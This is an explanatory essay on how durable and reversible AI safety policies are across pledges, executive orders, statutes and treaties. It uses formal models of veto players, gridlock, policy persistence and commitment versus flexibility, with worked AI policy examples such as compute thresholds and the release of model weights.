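# How stable and how reversible AI safety policy is under political and organisational constraints

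## AI safety policy and what it takes to reverse it

AI safety policy is the set of rules and promises by which governments and companies try to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. These are mostly large-scale dangers, such as AI help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Some of these policies are laws, but many are documents that a company wrote for itself and can rewrite. Most apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

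The policies set broadly similar duties for those companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 survey from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine of them, including six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, and the commitments that AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four duties recur throughout: write a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks, and reduce them. But the policies differ in legal force. One is a bill that a governor vetoed, some are statutes that carry fines, and others are not binding. A company can therefore have the same duty under a law that only a legislature can repeal and under a voluntary commitment that its own chief executive can withdraw at any time.

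### Who has to agree

The table orders the main instruments roughly by who must agree to undo them, with US procedure for the public ones. (Political scientists call a person or body whose agreement a change requires a *veto player*.)

| Instrument | Who must agree to undo it | Procedure | Shortest lawful time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company's leadership | An announcement, or nothing | Same day |
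| Frontier safety framework | The leadership, sometimes with the board | A new version; in California, publication with reasons | Same day, with reasons due within 30 days |
| Voluntary accord | Each signatory, for itself | None | Same day |
| Executive order | The president | A new order | Same day |
| Agency rule | The agency, usually with White House review | Proposal, public comment, final rule with reasons | Usually months; days if the agency shows good cause |
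| Statute | House, Senate and president, or two thirds of both houses | A new statute | Days if all agree; otherwise no limit |
| Treaty | One state to leave, normally all to end it | Notice under the treaty's terms | The notice period, often 3 to 12 months |

The time needed to reverse an instrument on this ladder rises sharply only once, between the executive order and the agency rule. The first four instruments can all be lawfully reversed in a day, and they differ mostly in how much embarrassment the reversal causes and to whom.

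Frontier safety frameworks are a partial exception. These are developers' published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and until recently they were only pledges. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires a developer that trains models with more than 10^26 operations and takes in over $500 million a year to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law therefore still allows a developer to weaken its framework openly, and Anthropic could still drop its pledge to pause development in February 2026. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

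Voluntary accords have even less to keep them in place. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team that verifies them, an outside auditor, and a board committee. No one can enforce these commitments in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. A signatory could therefore do very little without withdrawing.

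An executive order is a US president's directive to federal agencies. It has the force of law when it rests on a valid presidential power, but a later president can revoke it alone and "without delay" (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service guide). President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI safety this way in January 2025. Drafts usually go through the budget office and the Justice Department first, but a 1962 executive order set up that procedure, there is no penalty for skipping it, and presidents have issued significant orders without it. Congress can cancel an order that rests on power it delegated, but it seldom does, because the president can veto the bill. One study that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4 percent of orders.

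Agency rules are slower to undo because the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal rulemaking, treats repeal as rulemaking. The agency must publish a proposal, take comments and explain its decision, and a court can set the result aside if the agency skipped a step. The Act sets no minimum comment period, so the "months" in the table reflect usual practice rather than a legal minimum. The repeal process gives some protection to rules that agencies issue under an executive order. When President Obama revoked two of his predecessor's orders in 2009, he also had to tell agency heads to rescind the rules and guidelines that carried them out.

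Whether a statute can be reversed depends almost entirely on votes and hardly at all on timing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate under a Republican president. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, and most bills need 60 senators to end debate. Neither party can therefore pass or repeal a federal AI statute alone. State statutes face an additional risk because Congress can displace them, which lawyers call *preemption*, without a vote by the state's legislators. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that one pending House bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas,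 although a co-author's revised outline would let stricter state laws survive.

Treaties are hard to place on the ladder because ending one is much harder than leaving one. Ending a treaty for everybody normally takes every party's consent, which makes treaties the hardest item in the table to abolish. But a single government can leave by giving notice. The notice period is three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and at least twelve under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties if a treaty has no exit clause but implies a right to leave. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers an AI agreement in which states ban training above a set amount of computation and verify one another's compliance. Such a ban would be worth little to the remaining parties once a major power had given notice.

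Policies can also become harder or easier to reverse. Congress can write an executive order's terms into a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia, and a president then has to follow the procedure in the statute. The EU's AI Act will be difficult to amend, but *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) lists the parts of it that can change more easily, through delegated acts, implementing acts, technical standards and a code of practice.

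*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which compares public rules on AI across several jurisdictions, concludes that the form of an instrument decides how long a protection lasts. Rights to challenge an automated decision were quick to create and easy to revoke when they came from the executive, and slow to create but durable when they came from a legislature. The general conclusion is probably too strong, even for the paper's own cases. Executive measures that made AI use visible to the public survived changes of administration, while the EU postponed part of its statute to December 2027. An instrument's form determines who can undo a policy, but not whether they will want to.

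### Repeal, delay, neglect and drift

Suppose a legislature passes a rule that, from January 2027, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations must test it for dangerous capabilities before release. The rule is now the *status quo*, the policy that stays in force if nobody agrees on a change. Suppose also that on the day of the vote, training a model that can help design a pathogen takes 2 × 10^26 operations, so the rule applies to it.

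A *reversal* is a decision that undoes a policy's main requirement. In the simplest case, the legislature repeals the rule. If it only changes the format of the test report, that is an *amendment*. The distinction depends on the change's effect on the policy. Raising the threshold to 10^30 would exempt everyone, so it ought to count as a reversal even though almost every word of the rule would stay the same.

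A legislature can postpone a testing rule instead of repealing it, for example by moving the start date to January 2029. The rule stays on the books, but a dangerous model released in 2028 still goes untested. Postponement takes the same votes as repeal but is easier to defend, because nobody has to say that the rule was wrong.

*Non-enforcement* needs no vote on the rule. The agency in charge opens no cases, or has no money to open them. Richards gives an American example of blocked funding. A 1943 executive order provided for a legal examining unit in the civil service, but Congress repeatedly passed spending laws, at least from 1997 to 2009, that forbade the use of funds to set it up. A later official can also end non-enforcement quietly.

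The last case is *drift*, in which a policy's effect changes without anyone deciding to change it, because the world changes while the policy's text does not. For example, as training methods improve, a dangerous model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train soon takes fewer than 10^26. The model then falls below the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the rule no longer covers the model it was written for, even if the agency enforces it diligently.

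Drift can be very fast here. Barnett collects estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, the imaginary model drops below the threshold in about two to eight months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the slow estimate with hardware. A model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. The wide range suggests that these estimates are very uncertain. One way to estimate the rate, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses to check its own estimates, is to choose a level of capability, find the first model that reached it, and then look for later models that reached it with less computation. This method depends on developers disclosing how much computation they used, or on someone estimating it well.

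A fixed compute threshold can also cover more models over time, because developers keep spending more on training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 operations (the EU's threshold) and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. The threshold can therefore burden a growing number of developers and still miss a model trained with less compute that has the capability its drafters worried about. Keeping the rule's effect constant would mean revising it about once a year, and each revision would need the agreement of everyone who could have blocked a repeal. California's lawmakers seem to have anticipated this, since SB 53 lets a state department recommend, but not adopt, new definitions of terms such as "frontier model".

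In three of these four endings, the hypothetical rule is never repealed, but a dangerous model still goes untested. Counting only repeals would classify the rule as stable in all three.

### Lasting, foreseeable, undoable

A policy is *stable* if it lasts, *predictable* if others can foresee what it will be, and *reversible* if someone can undo it without too much expense or disruption. A stable policy can easily be unpredictable or reversible, though people often talk as if stability and predictability go together and rule out reversibility.

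In April 1992, the first President Bush ordered US federal contractors to post a notice that workers need not join a union. President Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, the second President Bush restored it in February 2001, and President Obama revoked it again in January 2009, each within weeks of taking office. The policy was unstable, but a contractor who followed the elections could have predicted these changes well. However, Richards notes that Obama's order was still standing in March 2021, so anyone who expected another reversal in 2017 was wrong. A *sunset clause*, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, is more orderly, because the law may not last but everyone knows when the decision is due.

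Under the EU's AI Act, a company may face rules that are stable but unpredictable. The Act is hard to amend and will probably last a long time, but *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* notes that it is unclear what information would lead the EU to add a system to the Act's high-risk list or remove one. A developer can be confident that the list will exist in five years and still have little idea whether its product will be on it. According to the paper, this is not necessarily a flaw, because rules that try to foresee every contingency tend to fail in other ways.

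Undoing a policy does not necessarily undo its effects. A government that allows the release of a dangerous model can forbid such releases the following week, but copies of the first model will already be in circulation. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He classes refusal by states to accept inspection as reversible, and the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse. He considers it almost impossible to reverse continued progress in training methods or the creation or release of catastrophically dangerous models. These are the judgements of one researcher, whose institute favours stopping frontier development, and nobody has measured how reversible the developments are. The point about copies is hard to dispute, though, because the weights of the largest open models (the numbers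 that make up a trained system) take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive.

Restrictions also have effects that repeal cannot undo. If a mistaken rule delays a medicine by three years, the people who needed it in that time go without it. So "bearable cost" has to include the consequences of both restricting and permitting, as well as the votes and paperwork needed to change the text.

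### Two claims about constraint

Panelists in Washington defended two competing views of this on 1 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The *planning claim* is that limits on reversal are valuable because they let people rely on a policy. A developer will hire a testing team, and a citizen will count on a right to complain, only if the rule behind it is likely to outlive the next election. This is the logic of a *credible commitment*, a promise that others can rely on because whoever made it could not break it or would be harmed by doing so. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told the panel that companies need one consistent standard across all 50 states and that conflicting rules burden small businesses most. His association estimates that preemption would produce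 about $600 billion in federal savings through 2035, but the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how quickly firms would adopt AI. His argument is also about uniformity across states, while planning needs continuity over time. Companies could find it harder to plan around a national rulebook that changes with every president than around 50 state rulebooks that stay the same.

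According to the *lock-in claim*, the same limits keep mistakes in force by obstructing *error correction*, which is changing a policy because evidence shows that it does harm or fails at its purpose. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected on the panel to a proposed federal clause that would hold off state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Barnett's figures support his objection fairly well, since even at the slowest estimate, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 27 in three years. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* argues that where a failure can spread through connected systems, the harm from waiting multiplies, while the burdens of acting early often only add up. That favours governments that can tighten rules quickly. The argument has less bearing on whether they should also be able to loosen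 rules quickly, and it is hard to design a procedure that allows quick tightening but prevents quick loosening.

The disagreement is sharper for rules written early. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that the first wave of frontier rules aimed at systems that did not yet exist, so the costs came immediately and the benefits would come later, if at all. Such early rules are the most likely to contain mistakes, which is a reason to keep them easy to change, but there is also a case for protecting them because they have the fewest beneficiaries to defend them. Leicht preferred building expert bodies such as the AI safety institutes, whose founding met much less resistance than regulation did. The American institute has since lost the word "safety" from its name, but its successor still tests frontier models before release, which may support his preference.

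The dispute depends largely on why policies change when nothing stops them. If easily changed policies mostly change after elections or when a competitor releases a better model, with no new evidence about harm, then constraints prevent little learning, which supports the planning claim. If they mostly change after accidents and test results, while policies that are hard to change stay wrong for years after everyone knows it, that supports the lock-in claim. Some cases will support both, since a president can use the same power to tighten a rule within a week of an accident and to scrap it within a week of an election.

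## Formal models of why policies are hard to change

A policy can survive even when most of the people who could change it would prefer something different. Political scientists and economists have built several mathematical models of how this happens. In some, the voting rules let a few people block what the others want, while in others a majority could change the policy but has reasons not to. All of these models leave a lot out, but they specify exactly when a policy can change and by how much.

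### Veto players on a line

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) set out veto player theory as a way to compare countries by how easily they can change policy. When one party governs Britain alone, it is the only veto player. A coalition government has one veto player for each member party, and the United States has three, the House, the Senate and the president. Tsebelis argued that policy change becomes less likely as the number of veto players rises and as their views move apart.

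Suppose every possible law on testing AI models has a place on a line, from 0 (no testing) up to very strict rules. Three party leaders govern in coalition, and all three must agree to any change. Their ideal points, the policies they like best, are 2, 5 and 9, and each leader prefers whichever of two policies is closer to their ideal point.

If the status quo is 0, all three want a stricter law. The leader at 2 will accept anything between 0 and 4, because those points are closer to 2 than 0 is. The leaders at 5 and 9 would accept anything up to 10 and 18 respectively, so the law can move only to a point between 0 and 4. Tsebelis calls this range the *winset* of the status quo. If the status quo is 6, the winset is empty, because the leader at 2 rejects anything stricter and the leader at 9 rejects anything looser. The same is true for every status quo from 2 to 9.

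Where the law ends up within the winset depends on who writes the proposal. With the status quo at 0, the leader at 2 would propose 2, while the leader at 9 would propose a point just short of 4, the limit of what the others would accept. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) concludes that Congress has more influence over US legislation than the president, because Congress writes the bill and the president can only sign or veto it.

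Counting veto players can be misleading. If the leader at 5 left the coalition, the frozen range would still run from 2 to 9. Adding ten members between 2 and 9 wouldn't widen it either, but adding one at 12 would. Tsebelis calls a player whose veto adds nothing "absorbed", and his example is a French president from the same camp as the parliamentary majority. When President Mitterrand instead faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its government's ordinances, and the majority had to pass the measures as ordinary laws, which he couldn't veto.

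Suppose new test results convince all three leaders that AI models are more dangerous than they had thought, and each ideal point rises by 3, to 5, 8 and 12. If the status quo is 6, the law stays there even though all three leaders have moved towards stricter rules, because the leader now at 5 still finds it slightly too strict. If the evidence raises each ideal point by 6 instead, to 8, 11 and 15, all three find the law too loose, and it can move to any point between 6 and 10.

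The model therefore allows both long inertia and sudden change, but whether change is sudden depends on factors outside the model. The law can change once the ideal points have risen by more than 4, but just past that threshold the winset is tiny. After a rise of 4.5, only laws between 6 and 7 can pass. If evidence came in gradually and legislators acted on it immediately, the law would rise in small steps. A big jump requires either evidence that arrives all at once, as after an accident, or legislators who return to the subject only every few years, when a large shift in opinion has built up. Budget statistics show many tiny changes and a few very large ones, so at least one of these conditions is probably common.

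Evidence can also widen the frozen range. If an incident moves the leader at 9 up to 14, but moves the leader at 2 down to 1 by persuading her that testing rules are useless, the range grows from 2–9 to 1–14.

Drift is another problem in this model. Suppose the ideal points stay at 2, 5 and 9, but the real strictness of a rule that started at 6 falls each year as training gets cheaper. The leaders can't repair the rule when it reaches 5, 4 or 3, because the leader at 2 prefers a weaker one. All three want to tighten it only once it falls below 2, and by then they can't restore its original strictness. From 1, they can raise it no higher than 3.

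Much of the early evidence for the theory came from Europe. Tsebelis counted significant labour laws in sixteen European countries and found fewer of them where the veto players were ideologically further apart. He also points to the Single European Act of 1987, which replaced unanimity among European governments with qualified majority voting on many subjects. Hundreds of laws followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years. The voting rule was not the only cause, though, since governments adopted it largely because they wanted the single market.

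Robert Franzese's study of budget deficits, as described by Tsebelis, bears more directly on whether constraints are good or bad. Countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing fiscal habits. Italy had high debt and kept running high deficits, while Switzerland had low debt and kept running low ones. Tsebelis concludes that whether people like stability will depend on whether they like the status quo, and he is surprised by how often this is overlooked.

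### The votes that matter in Congress

Veto player theory works best where parties vote as blocs, which they often don't do in the US Congress. Keith Krehbiel's theory of *pivotal politics* starts instead from the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster (a refusal to end debate) and the two-thirds majority in both houses needed to override a veto. Krehbiel argues that the pivotal vote is the one that reaches either threshold, rather than the one that completes a simple majority.

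A simple example ignores the House and gives the 100 senators ideal points from 1 to 100, one at each number, where higher numbers again mean stricter AI rules. The president is at 10. Tightening a law over his veto needs 67 votes, so supporters need every senator from 34 to 100, and senator 34 will join them only if the law is currently below 34. The president would sign a bill to loosen the law, but passing it needs 60 votes, so supporters need every senator from 1 to 60, and senator 60 will join them only if the law is currently above 60. A law between 34 and 60 therefore can't be tightened or loosened, and researchers call this range the *gridlock interval*.

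If a president at 90 takes over, the stuck range becomes 41 to 67, the same width as before. The calculation depends only on where the pivotal senators and the president stand, not on which party controls the Senate. Krehbiel (1996), *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, uses this reasoning to argue that gridlock occurs under both unified and divided government.

But a new president does make it possible to change some stuck laws. In the imaginary Senate, a law at 38 was stuck under the president at 10, but senators can tighten it under the president at 90. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give family leave as a real example of a policy stuck this way. The first President Bush vetoed family leave bills in 1990 and 1992, and Congress failed to override him. President Clinton signed one in February 1993, about two weeks after taking office.

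Democrats have 56 senators in the Congress elected on 3 November 2026, counting independents who side with them. A recount raised their House total by one to 260, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026). Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
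|---|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 to 262 | 28 to 30 |

The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat agrees. Absences lower the number of votes needed to override a veto, which takes two thirds of the members voting. If ten Republican senators were absent, the number needed in the Senate would fall from 67 to 60. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes regardless of how many senators vote, as long as no seat is vacant.

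Democrats need only four Republican senators to pass an AI bill that President Trump would sign, but they need 11, plus about 30 House Republicans, to pass one over his veto. Abolishing the filibuster, which a simple majority of senators can do, would therefore not help Democrats pass a bill that he opposes. Republicans would find it even harder to loosen an existing federal law, since they would need 16 Democratic senators to end debate and more than 40 House Democrats for a majority. An existing federal AI statute is fairly safe until at least January 2029, unless a substantial part of one party changes its mind.

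That could happen, because positions on AI don't follow party lines very closely. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several bills with sponsors from both parties, including one by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy that would make companies liable for hacking by their AI agents. On 9 November, senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permitting that also aims to protect other electricity customers from the costs of data centres. That is more than two thirds, but it was a procedural vote in the outgoing Senate, and some of the 73 may oppose the final text.

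The model's main prediction is that Congress passes fewer important laws when the gridlock interval is wider. *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws* (2017) acknowledges that earlier tests had found no strong support for this. The article separated landmark laws that involve ideological conflict from those that don't, and with that division the results were consistent with the prediction. The division makes sense because a model that orders legislators from left to right can't predict votes on questions that don't divide them that way. Some AI questions may be of that kind. We know how many seats each party holds, but not who the fourth or eleventh Republican would be on an AI bill.

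### When a majority could act but doesn't

Even under simple majority rule, when nobody has a veto, voters can reject a reform that would benefit most of them. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that this can happen when people don't know in advance who will gain.

Suppose there are 100 voters. A reform will certainly give 49 of them a gain of 5 each. Of the other 51, 20 will gain 5 and 31 will lose 5, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 51 therefore expects (20 × 5 − 31 × 5) ÷ 51, or about −1.1, and votes no. The reform fails by 51 to 49. If it had come into force, 69 voters would have been better off and would have defeated any attempt to repeal it by 69 to 31.

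Every voter in this example is rational, none is averse to risk, and all can work out that the reform would produce a net gain of 190. The 69 winners could promise to compensate the 31 losers, but they would have the votes to break that promise after the reform. A trial period wouldn't help either, because the 51 can foresee that 69 voters would choose to make the reform permanent, so they would vote against the trial too. Identifying the winners before the vote would help, because 69 people would then vote yes.

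The opposite mistake, passing a bad reform, is easier to correct. Suppose 49 voters are certain to lose 5, and of the other 51, 30 will gain 5 and 21 will lose 5, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 51 expects to gain about 0.9, so the reform passes by 51 to 49. Then 70 of the 100 voters discover they have lost, and they repeal it. Because voters learn a reform's effects by trying it, they never find out that a reform they rejected was good. This supports part of the lock-in claim, since a mistake can last a long time even when a bare majority could correct it at any moment.

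Small AI developers could be in the position of the 51. If a testing rule applies only above a certain revenue, some will grow past the threshold and have to pay for the tests, while others will stay below it and gain from the burden on larger competitors. If most expect to grow, they may all oppose the rule, including those that would have gained.

Firms can also make a policy harder to remove by investing around it. In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris (1999) modelled people who respond to a policy by taking actions that make it more valuable to them, which gives them more reason to spend money defending it. Suppose a company wants an exemption from a safety test. The exemption is worth 4 to the company and does 3 of harm to the public, and the government grants or keeps it if the company would spend more on lobbying than the public loses. The company gets the exemption and designs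 its products around it, so that losing it would now cost the company 9. Later, new evidence shows that the harm to the public is 6. A government deciding for the first time would refuse the exemption, because the company would spend at most 4 to get it. But the company will now spend up to 9 to keep it, so the exemption stays.

The same process can protect strict rules. If a law requires outside audits, auditing firms will hire staff for them and then lobby against repeal. This suggests that a policy is easiest to reverse soon after its adoption. An expectation of repeal can also be self-fulfilling. If companies expect an early repeal, they won't build anything around the policy, so nobody will have much reason to oppose repeal.

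The US policy of allowing chip exports to China may be at that early stage. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but that none had shipped as of May. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. On Coate and Morris's account, the decision should be easier to reverse now than after several years of deliveries, when sellers and customers would have more to lose.

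Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, show that legislators may reject a change they all want today because it will become the status quo tomorrow. Suppose that two legislators must both agree to replace a loose AI law, and a wave of cyberattacks makes a strict law worth 2 more than the loose one to each of them this year. For the five years after that, the first legislator will prefer the strict law by 0.5 a year and the second will prefer the loose law by 0.5 a year. If they adopt the strict law now, the first will later block any return to the loose one. The second would gain 2 this year but lose 2.5 over the following five, so she votes no and the loose law stays in place.

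Their later disagreement is milder than the emergency but lasts longer. If it lasted only three years, she would lose 1.5 and vote yes. Dziuda and Loeper found that patient legislators with very similar preferences can behave as if their interests were strongly opposed, and in some cases never agree on anything.

A sunset clause would solve the problem in this example, because the loose law would return automatically after a year, but only if the legislator believes the expiry date will hold. The proposal to pause state AI laws for three years raises the same issue. A senator who supports state laws might accept a short pause if she were sure that 41 senators would block its renewal. If she expected Congress to extend it every time, she would do better to reject it at the start, even if the first three years did no harm.

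### What the models assume

These models treat preferences as fixed until new evidence or an election changes them, but politicians also bargain and bluff. Before the November election, Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) quotes him as promising to become "Mr. Veto" and adding that "at some point we'll probably make deals." If he vetoed everything, every bill would need a two-thirds vote in both houses, whatever his views on AI. If he makes deals, he might sign an AI bill he dislikes in return for something else, and a model that places policies on a single line can't represent that trade.

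Congress can also attach a measure to a bill that nearly everyone needs, such as the annual defence bill or one of the 12 spending bills it has to pass each year to keep the government funded. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties are trying to attach limits on chip exports to the next defence bill. A president can't veto one part of a bill, so he would have to accept the export limits or reject the whole defence bill. Attaching measures to such bills is probably the most practical way past a veto in the next two years.

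It can also be unclear who the veto players are. The textbook chapter *Veto Players* notes that some vetoes arise from the political process itself, as when a party joins a coalition. In Congress, a committee chair can often kill a bill by never scheduling a vote on it, although the constitution gives chairs no such power. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, hasn't ruled out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. Until the House settles who handles AI bills, nobody can list everyone whose agreement a bill needs.

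People with no formal vote can also influence a decision. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 during a scandal, and five days later the board said it did not intend to bring him back. By 23 November the directors had reinstated him after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed them to, although formally only the directors had to agree. This decision was about a job, but an AI company's board could face similar pressure over a safety policy, and a veto player model of the company would leave that pressure out.

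For US policy on AI, the least realistic assumption in these models is that nobody can get round a veto. The National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026) predicts that the administration will keep using executive action while the president vetoes bills that lack support from both parties. For example, on 16 November, within two weeks of the election, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on renting restricted chips through overseas data centres. Members of Congress were still negotiating a permanent ban on Chinese companies' remote use of the most advanced US chips.

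Gridlock in Congress makes this kind of action more powerful. In the imaginary Senate, suppose that a policy is at 50 and a president at 10 has the legal authority to change it by order. He can move it to 34, because no bill to undo the change would get 67 votes. If he moved it any further, 67 senators would agree to reverse some of the change. A successor at 90 could then move the policy to 67. Under the same voting rules, a statute at 50 would have survived both presidents unchanged, while a policy that rests on executive orders could swing by 33 points every time the presidency changed hands.

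Richards cites a finding that Congress has modified fewer than 4 percent of executive orders. In the model, Congress never overturns an order because the president issues only orders that Congress would let stand. We should therefore expect a low rate even if Congress does limit what presidents do.

Judges can similarly use gridlock when they interpret statutes, because a divided legislature can't agree on a law to overrule them. Tsebelis's better example is the European Court of Justice, which issued its most important decisions on integration while new European laws needed unanimity. Researchers he cites found that the court became less active after governments moved to qualified majorities. He also gives the US Supreme Court's decision against school segregation as an example, but that ruling rested on the constitution, so even a united Congress could not have overruled it by an ordinary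 law.

A legislature can also delegate a decision to a body that can act alone. Tsebelis's example is US monetary policy, which Congress left to an independent agency so that changes wouldn't require the House, the Senate and the president to agree each time. A compute threshold that needs frequent revision is a good candidate for delegation too, although Congress would probably be too divided to reverse the agency's mistakes.

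## Formal models of commitment against flexibility

Veto models predict when a policy can change, but they don't show whether a government should want its policies to be easy to change. Economists have one well-known argument against easy change and another for it. The two can both be right because they rest on different assumptions about where uncertainty comes from.

### Why a government may gain by binding itself

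Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that always picks the best policy for the current situation can do worse than one that follows a fixed rule. This holds even if everyone agrees on the government's goal and the government knows exactly what its actions will do. In one example, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, it is worth building dams to protect them. People who foresee this build on the flood plain, and the government pays for the dams. A promise not to protect the houses would keep people away if they believed it, but they know the government will want to break it. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, meaning that the plan that was best in advance is no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out.

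In the two-period version of the model, people choose x₁ partly by predicting the government's later policy, π₂. By the time the government sets π₂, x₁ is in the past, so a government that optimises at that point, even one that takes the whole future into account, has no reason to consider how expectations of π₂ affected x₁. Its choice is the best overall only if that effect is zero or makes no difference to welfare.

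Incident reporting by AI companies could involve a commitment problem. Suppose a government promises not to fine a company for dangerous model behaviour that the company reports. Each report is worth 10 to the public because other developers can fix the same fault, and a fine would be worth another 2. Once it has the report, the government gains by fining the company. A company that foresees this won't report, and the public gets nothing. A law that barred the government from using the reports as evidence would therefore make the government better off. A government that expects to need many more reports might keep its word without such a law, but one that is about to leave office has less reason to.

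A company can also benefit from binding itself. A pledge to pause development when safeguards fall short can help a developer recruit staff and reassure regulators, but the developer has more to lose by keeping the pledge if a competitor is close behind when the time comes to pause. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause pledge fits this pattern.

Kydland and Prescott also warn about frequent correction. They simulated a government that repeatedly measured how firms invest and reset a tax credit accordingly. In one run the economy improved for two rounds, then deteriorated until the results were worse than they would have been with a constant credit. In another run the swings grew with every round. These were invented economies, but a regulator that keeps changing a compute threshold could have similar trouble if developers plan their training around the next change.

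Their remedy was simple rules that are slow to change except in emergencies. Congress might, for example, pass rules on taxes and money that take effect only after two years. Two years is a very long time in AI, given how quickly training gets cheaper. An emergency exception would help, but how much would depend on who can declare an emergency.

### Why it may gain by keeping its options open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible decisions, such as developing a wilderness. They concluded that when such a decision has uncertain costs, efficient policy will generally restrict the activity to some extent, because people can act on what they learn later only if they haven't already gone ahead.

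A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights can do better by waiting, even if publishing now would be beneficial on average. Suppose publishing now brings a benefit of 4 this year. From next year on, the model will bring a further benefit of 10 if it is harmless (a 60% chance) or cause a harm of 12 if it is dangerous (40%). Publishing now is therefore worth 4 + 6 − 4.8 = 5.2 on average. If the company instead waits a year for test results and publishes only if the model is harmless, it expects 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting gives up this year's benefit of 4 but avoids an expected harm of 4.8.

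That 4.8 is the *quasi-option value*, the value of being able to act on what one learns. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) distinguishes it from the option value used in investment theory, which here is 0.8, the gain left after subtracting the 4 lost by waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the ignorance. If the tests couldn't distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one, the company would give up 4 and gain nothing.

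Regulation can also be hard to undo. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* argues that governments rarely repeal rules, so regulating is like making an investment whose cost nobody can fully recover. This is a reason to wait before regulating. I think the argument for waiting before publishing a model's weights is stronger, because a legislature with enough votes can repeal a rule, but nobody can recall the copies of a model.

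Kydland and Prescott describe economic planning as a game against rational agents, whereas Arrow and Fisher's problem is a game against nature. In AI policy, expectations about the law can affect whether a company hires a testing team, but not whether a model can help design a pathogen. Commitment therefore helps a government influence what people do in anticipation of a policy, while flexibility helps it respond to what the technology turns out to do. A government can sometimes have both by committing to a rule that depends on evidence, such as "no release until the model passes this test", but only for the kinds of evidence it thought of when it wrote the rule.

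David Collingridge described a harder problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can steer it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The example of the model weights raises the same problem if a competitor may publish an equally dangerous model at the end of the year whatever the company does. If the chance of that is more than one in six, the company no longer gains by waiting.

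Collingridge's answer to this problem, known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, was to prefer decisions whose mistakes are easy to find and correct. For an AI company, that could mean offering a new model only through its own servers at first, so that it can withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

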